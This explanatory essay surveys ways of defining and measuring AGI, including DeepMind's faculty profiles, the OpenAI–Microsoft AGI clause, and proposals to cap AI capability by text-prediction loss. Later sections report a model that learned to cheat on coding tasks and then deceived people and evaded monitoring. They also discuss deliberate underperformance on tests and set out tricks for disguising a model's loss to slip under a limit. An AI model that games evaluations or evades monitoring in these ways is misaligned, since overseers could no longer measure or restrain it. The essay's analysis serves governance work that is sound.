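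The two lists weight some skills very differently. Planning is worth one point out of 100 in *A Definition of AGI*, but it is a main part of one of DeepMind's ten faculties. Speed is worth ten points in *A Definition of AGI*, while DeepMind recommends measuring it separately because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

Their testing protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and each should isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population in age, sex and other demographic traits, but include only people who have finished secondary school. Finally, evaluators calculate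 the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile with margins of error.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. This standard is stricter than matching half the sample, because few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% of people would meet it. A system that fell just short on one faculty could be more broadly capable than most people in the sample.

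Comparing each result with people could make the scale easier to revise. Suppose DeepMind replaces its memory test in 2028. If it gives the new test to a similar sample of adults, "better than 70% of people" means much the same as before, even if no model has taken both tests. But each new test has to be given to a new sample of people, which takes time and money. The scale also stops distinguishing between models once they outperform everyone in the sample.

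DeepMind evaluates the whole system, including its tools and harness. Burnell and colleagues think it will become impractical to separate a model from the software around it, and that testing the model alone would reveal little about the product people use. They accept that tools can spoil a test, as when a system can search the internet during a history quiz meant to measure its memory. At a minimum, they want the people who take the test to have the same tools. Their framework is also neutral about how memory works, so the agent that saves its notes in a file would be more likely to get credit than under *A Definition of AGI*.

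The paper profiles three invented systems but no real model, because many of the tests did not exist yet. DeepMind found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so it held a contest on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Entrants could design tests for any of these five abilities and try them on frontier models. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per ability and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

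The competition accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April, with results due on 1 June. In a month, entrants could write some clever tasks and find out which ones current models fail, but they would hardly have time to give the tasks to a representative sample of adults. Even the winning entries would therefore probably need more work before they could be used to fill in a profile.

### What can change, and who decides

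| | *Levels of AGI* | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | None fixed | Best available at the time | Private tests, many still to be written |
| Weights | None; "most" tasks must pass | Equal, but open to change | No total across faculties |
| Abilities | Open-ended | Ten; other choices possible | Ten, as a starting point |
| Endpoint | Named levels | 100% | No single pass mark |
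| Who grades | Nobody named | Anyone | Evaluators, with an independent check |
| Models rated | Several from 2023 | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

Some of these changes are easy to apply to old models. Hendrycks and colleagues published every component of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores, so anyone can recalculate the totals with different weights. Leaving out speed, as DeepMind does, raises GPT-5 from 57% to 60% and keeps GPT-4 at 27%. Adding an eleventh ability on which both models score zero lowers GPT-5 to 52% and GPT-4 to 25%.

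Adding new tests or abilities to a scale is harder, because somebody has to run the old models again. If a grader added metacognition and GPT-4 were no longer available, GPT-4's published score of 27% and a new model's score would be on different scales with the same name.

Control of the scales is also a problem. DeepMind would be grading its own products under its framework, so the independent check is essential. *A Definition of AGI* comes mostly from universities and non-profits, and anyone can use it to grade AI systems, but nobody has to, and its website had no new scores after ten months. A fixed grading schedule and a named grader would probably help it more than further work on the weights.

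### Do human categories fit machines?

Both lists of ten abilities come from research on people, and there is good reason to doubt that they suit AI. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards usually does well on other tasks that require holding several things in mind. A computer program can reverse a string of any length without being able to do anything else. So a score that is good evidence of a person's other abilities can be almost worthless as evidence of a machine's.

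Tests of human intelligence can also miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Psychologists find broad abilities by studying how people's scores differ, so a skill that hardly varies between people does not show up in their data. Some of AI's most obvious weaknesses are in such skills. Todd's list includes organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, noticing a scam, and learning from experience over more than about a week. He suspects that even a score of 100% on the definition's ten abilities would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

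*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the literature on human testing, which has a definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues did draw on that literature. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, rates their approach highly for building on a century of test design and for specifying exactly which people AI has to match. It finds their approach less clear on whether a system that does every task when asked, but never acts on its own initiative, counts as AGI.

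Burnell and colleagues concede much of the objection. They think it likely that some aspects of human thinking won't matter in machines, and are certain that AI will develop abilities their list doesn't cover. They reply that the framework is only a starting point, and that it measures what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They draw on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores, which helps them include abilities such as attention that vary less visibly between healthy people.

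The best defence of measuring AI against a list of human abilities is that these are the right categories for judging whether AI has matched humans. A machine's other talents don't make up for a human ability it lacks. This defence justifies the choice of abilities better than the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues agree that evaluators still have to show, for each ability, that a machine's score on a short test predicts what it can do in longer, ordinary tasks.

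### Moving the endpoint

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", and they wrote their definition partly to stop it moving. But they allow other tasks and weights, so a company with a strong model could choose easy tests and announce a score of 100%, or a sceptic could keep adding abilities so that no model ever reached that score.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for five levels, the last of which is "Full AGI". To reach the third, for example, a system must keep improving on at least one kind of task for at least seven consecutive days. The scale allows users in each field to tighten the thresholds over time. If they cannot also loosen them, revisions can only make "Full AGI" harder to reach.

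Keeping the endpoint fixed doesn't settle much if the endpoint is low. The consultancy Forrester published a definition of AGI and declared 13 months later, in September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra met it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises the industry for extending the definition whenever models catch up, and Forrester deserves some credit for keeping to its own. But its definition has four stages, and Astra had reached only the first, at which models work within one field under close supervision. Todd and most of the researchers he cites would not call that AGI.

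A scale's tests can change without moving its endpoint if its makers keep the two separate. For instance, they could fix the definition of AGI, such as one based on a well-educated adult, and give a version number to everything used to measure it. Each new version would include new scores for at least some of the old models and a reason for each change that did not depend on which model had just done well. Then, if GPT-5's score fell from 57% to 52%, readers could tell whether the graders had found a mistake, added an ability or changed the definition of AGI.

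### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the history. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the agreement gave it valuable rights to OpenAI's technology. If the board made that declaration, Microsoft would lose its rights to anything developed afterwards. OpenAI wanted this clause because its stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and it did not want AGI to belong to one company.

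According to Huxiu, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft never made clear what AGI was. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which states a purpose but gives no test for whether a system qualifies. OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and the most to gain from doing so, while Microsoft had an equally strong reason to say that any given system fell short.

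OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement three times. In 2023 they added a second trigger based on profit, reportedly around $100 billion. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft received about 27% of it, they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they removed the AGI triggers. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

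Each version solved one problem and left another. Accountants can verify a profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit doesn't measure intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions too. A panel takes the decision away from the interested parties, but its members would still have needed a standard for judging whether a system was AGI. Even a published score could have caused a dispute. If the contract had defined AGI as an average of 95% on the ten abilities, a model with full marks on nine of them and half marks on memory storage would have qualified. Microsoft could have argued that the model's memory was too weak for AGI, while OpenAI could have replied that its average met the contract's definition. Fixed dates avoid disputes over whether AGI has been reached, but they also remove the original protection, because Microsoft keeps its rights until they expire, even if OpenAI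 builds AGI sooner.

On 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the remark as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era has begun, and points out that such a claim is hard to prove wrong. He calls Astra "proto-AGI".

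Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events. A year earlier, a similar statement from OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's rights to future models, but by September 2026 Brockman could make one without contractual consequences.

His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Chen's figure can't be compared with the 57% for GPT-5 because it was not based on the same list of abilities.

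Todd suggests naming more specific milestones instead, such as an AI that can replace all the programmers at an AI company, or one that can do most remote work for no more than a skilled person costs. These would suit a contract better than "AGI" because an outsider could check whether the programmers were still needed. People could still dispute whether a milestone had been met, since a company might keep its programmers for reasons unrelated to what its models can do.

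## Text prediction as a proposed yardstick for limits on AI

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied money to a declaration of AGI. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed restrictions that would depend on how capable AI becomes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Developers would agree on these limits and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

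OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised a similar idea, that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, but it gave no unit for capability.

Eight days before the new proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers should report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to pass common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki does not specify where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

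### How perplexity works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, in a stage called pretraining. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next piece. If a text has *N* pieces, and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 to the next four words of a text. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, an average of 1.75. The model's perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, which is equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.21 here.

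This measure avoids several problems with exams. Exam answers are usually marked right or wrong, but the loss falls slightly even when a model raises the probability of the correct word from 40% to 41%. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write an answer key. People also write new text every day, so evaluators can choose passages written after a model's training data ends. A deeper reason for using the measure, according to Pachocki, is that the other methods of building AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

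Perplexity still has a floor, because text is partly unpredictable. A reader who sees "my new phone number ends in" can do no better than give each digit a 10% chance. A model's loss is the sum of this unavoidable uncertainty and the model's avoidable error, and Pachocki accepts that nobody knows how large the unavoidable part is. A drop in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but half of it if the floor is 0.72. Developers could therefore be close to saturation without knowing it, as they could on an exam with an unknown noise ceiling.

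### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its models' losses with the essay. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

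The text was OpenAI's internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). Private code is less likely than public text to be in training data, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so their scores on it may exaggerate their general improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results. This somewhat supports the method, though he could not test OpenAI's models.

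The figures also don't show a period of rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizons rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most of OpenAI's progress in this period came from the second stage of training, which includes reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what earned a reward. The loss began to fall quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

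Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a limit because developers would have to choose a number such as 0.70 before knowing what a model at that level could do. OpenAI also wants limits relative to people, and no loss value corresponds to human ability at mathematics or cybersecurity.

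### Why companies' scores don't match

Models split text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words, and each family of models does this differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character sentence equally well, each giving it a total probability equivalent to 40 bits of surprise. If one splits the sentence into 20 tokens, it averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. If the other splits it into 25 tokens, it averages 1.6 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 3.

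Dividing by the number of characters fixes this, because both models average 0.4 bits per character. Ivanov made a similar correction. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether it corrected for the change. The new scheme has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens and so a higher loss per token. Without a correction, OpenAI's chart would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

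Another problem is that training a model for chat can make it far more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. If a forum post breaks off in the middle of an angry, misspelt sentence, a model fresh from pretraining predicts more text in the same style, while a chat model may predict a polite, correctly spelt reply. The proposal therefore uses the loss at the end of pretraining. But customers normally get only the finished model, so an inspector would need the company's help to measure the earlier one.

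### Anthropic's answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with its loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company used its own data and units. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

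Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a far better measure of capability than training compute. Anthropic's own record supports this, since most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit set at that amount would have missed them.

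But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. The table, based on figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
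| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the text-prediction loss hardly changed. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

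Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable.

A developer could get around a limit with a subtler trick. Suppose models must have a loss of at least 0.80, and a new model has a loss of 0.76. Its developer adds a step that multiplies every probability by 0.95 and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over all possible tokens. This raises the loss by about −ln 0.95, or 0.05, to 0.81. The model still ranks possible next tokens in the same order, and the developer can remove the step after the test. An inspector who could read the code would catch this. It would be harder to object if the developer moved some of its best training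 text from the first stage of training to the second, which would raise the measured loss and might leave the finished model just as capable.

Developers could also game an index of test results, but Kaplan thinks they would lose more by doing so. The finished model would have to fail tasks, and customers would notice if the version they bought was equally weak.

The third objection is that companies facing a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Such training rewards whatever scores well, including cheating the grader misses. In research from November 2025, Anthropic found that a model trained on programming tasks began to deceive people and evade monitoring after it learned to cheat on them. Kaplan supports the objection with Anthropic's measurements of its models' behaviour, though he calls them only suggestive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring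 Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares the worry about reinforcement learning but thinks Kaplan takes those measurements too literally.

Kaplan would combine several measures which, according to oaoage, would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

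Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the first and third objections apply mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone. If a high score on a broad set of tests could trigger the same restrictions, a company would gain less by moving its effort into reinforcement learning. The second objection remains, because a company could still disguise its model's loss.

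Pachocki continued to stress perplexity after the reply. In an interview published on 7 December, parts of which Mowshowitz quotes, he said the coming months might bring breakthroughs in pretraining and "dramatically faster progress on perplexity". If he is right, developers would get an earlier warning from the loss than from Kaplan's measures of finished models, because they can calculate the loss before the second stage of training begins.

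### How much a limit could slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much of AI progress a limit on perplexity would not restrict. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52% of that improvement (95% range 35% to 75%) did not depend on better text prediction.

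If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it applies, especially once a limit is in force, because companies would then put more money and staff into the second stage of training. That could make progress at a fixed loss faster than in his data. He adds that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

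Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and asked other companies to publish theirs. Mowshowitz also supports using it, as one of several measures. Publishing perplexity has some value even if nobody agrees on a limit, since a sudden fall in a company's figure would be a reason to look more closely at its next model.

### When developers want a low score

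Companies that compete on a leaderboard want their models to look as capable as possible. If a measure triggers restrictions, they have a reason to make the same models look weak, which for perplexity means reporting a high loss.

Many of the usual protections don't help against deliberate underperformance. A model can deliberately do badly even on a private test set. A company with several versions of a model could submit the weakest, the reverse of what Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Faulty answer keys also become a safety problem, because a limit set at 95% might never apply if the test's noise ceiling is 94%.

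Revising a test also becomes more contentious when restrictions depend on its scores. If test makers add harder questions, scores fall, and developers could build more capable models before any restriction applied. The test makers would have to work out how scores on the two versions correspond and adjust the limit to match, and companies close to the limit would have a strong interest in how they did it.

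One partial remedy is to base limits on results that companies also use to sell their models. A developer that deliberately did badly on a well-known programming test would lose customers. Perplexity offers little of this protection, because few buyers choose a model by how well it predicts a company's private code. The remedy is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use, because a bad result would not drive customers away.

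Another approach is to limit the inputs to development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid it, so in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. A company could not evade such a limit by making its model look weak, but inspectors would need to see what its computers were doing. They would also have to judge whether a project described as safety research was making the next model more capable.
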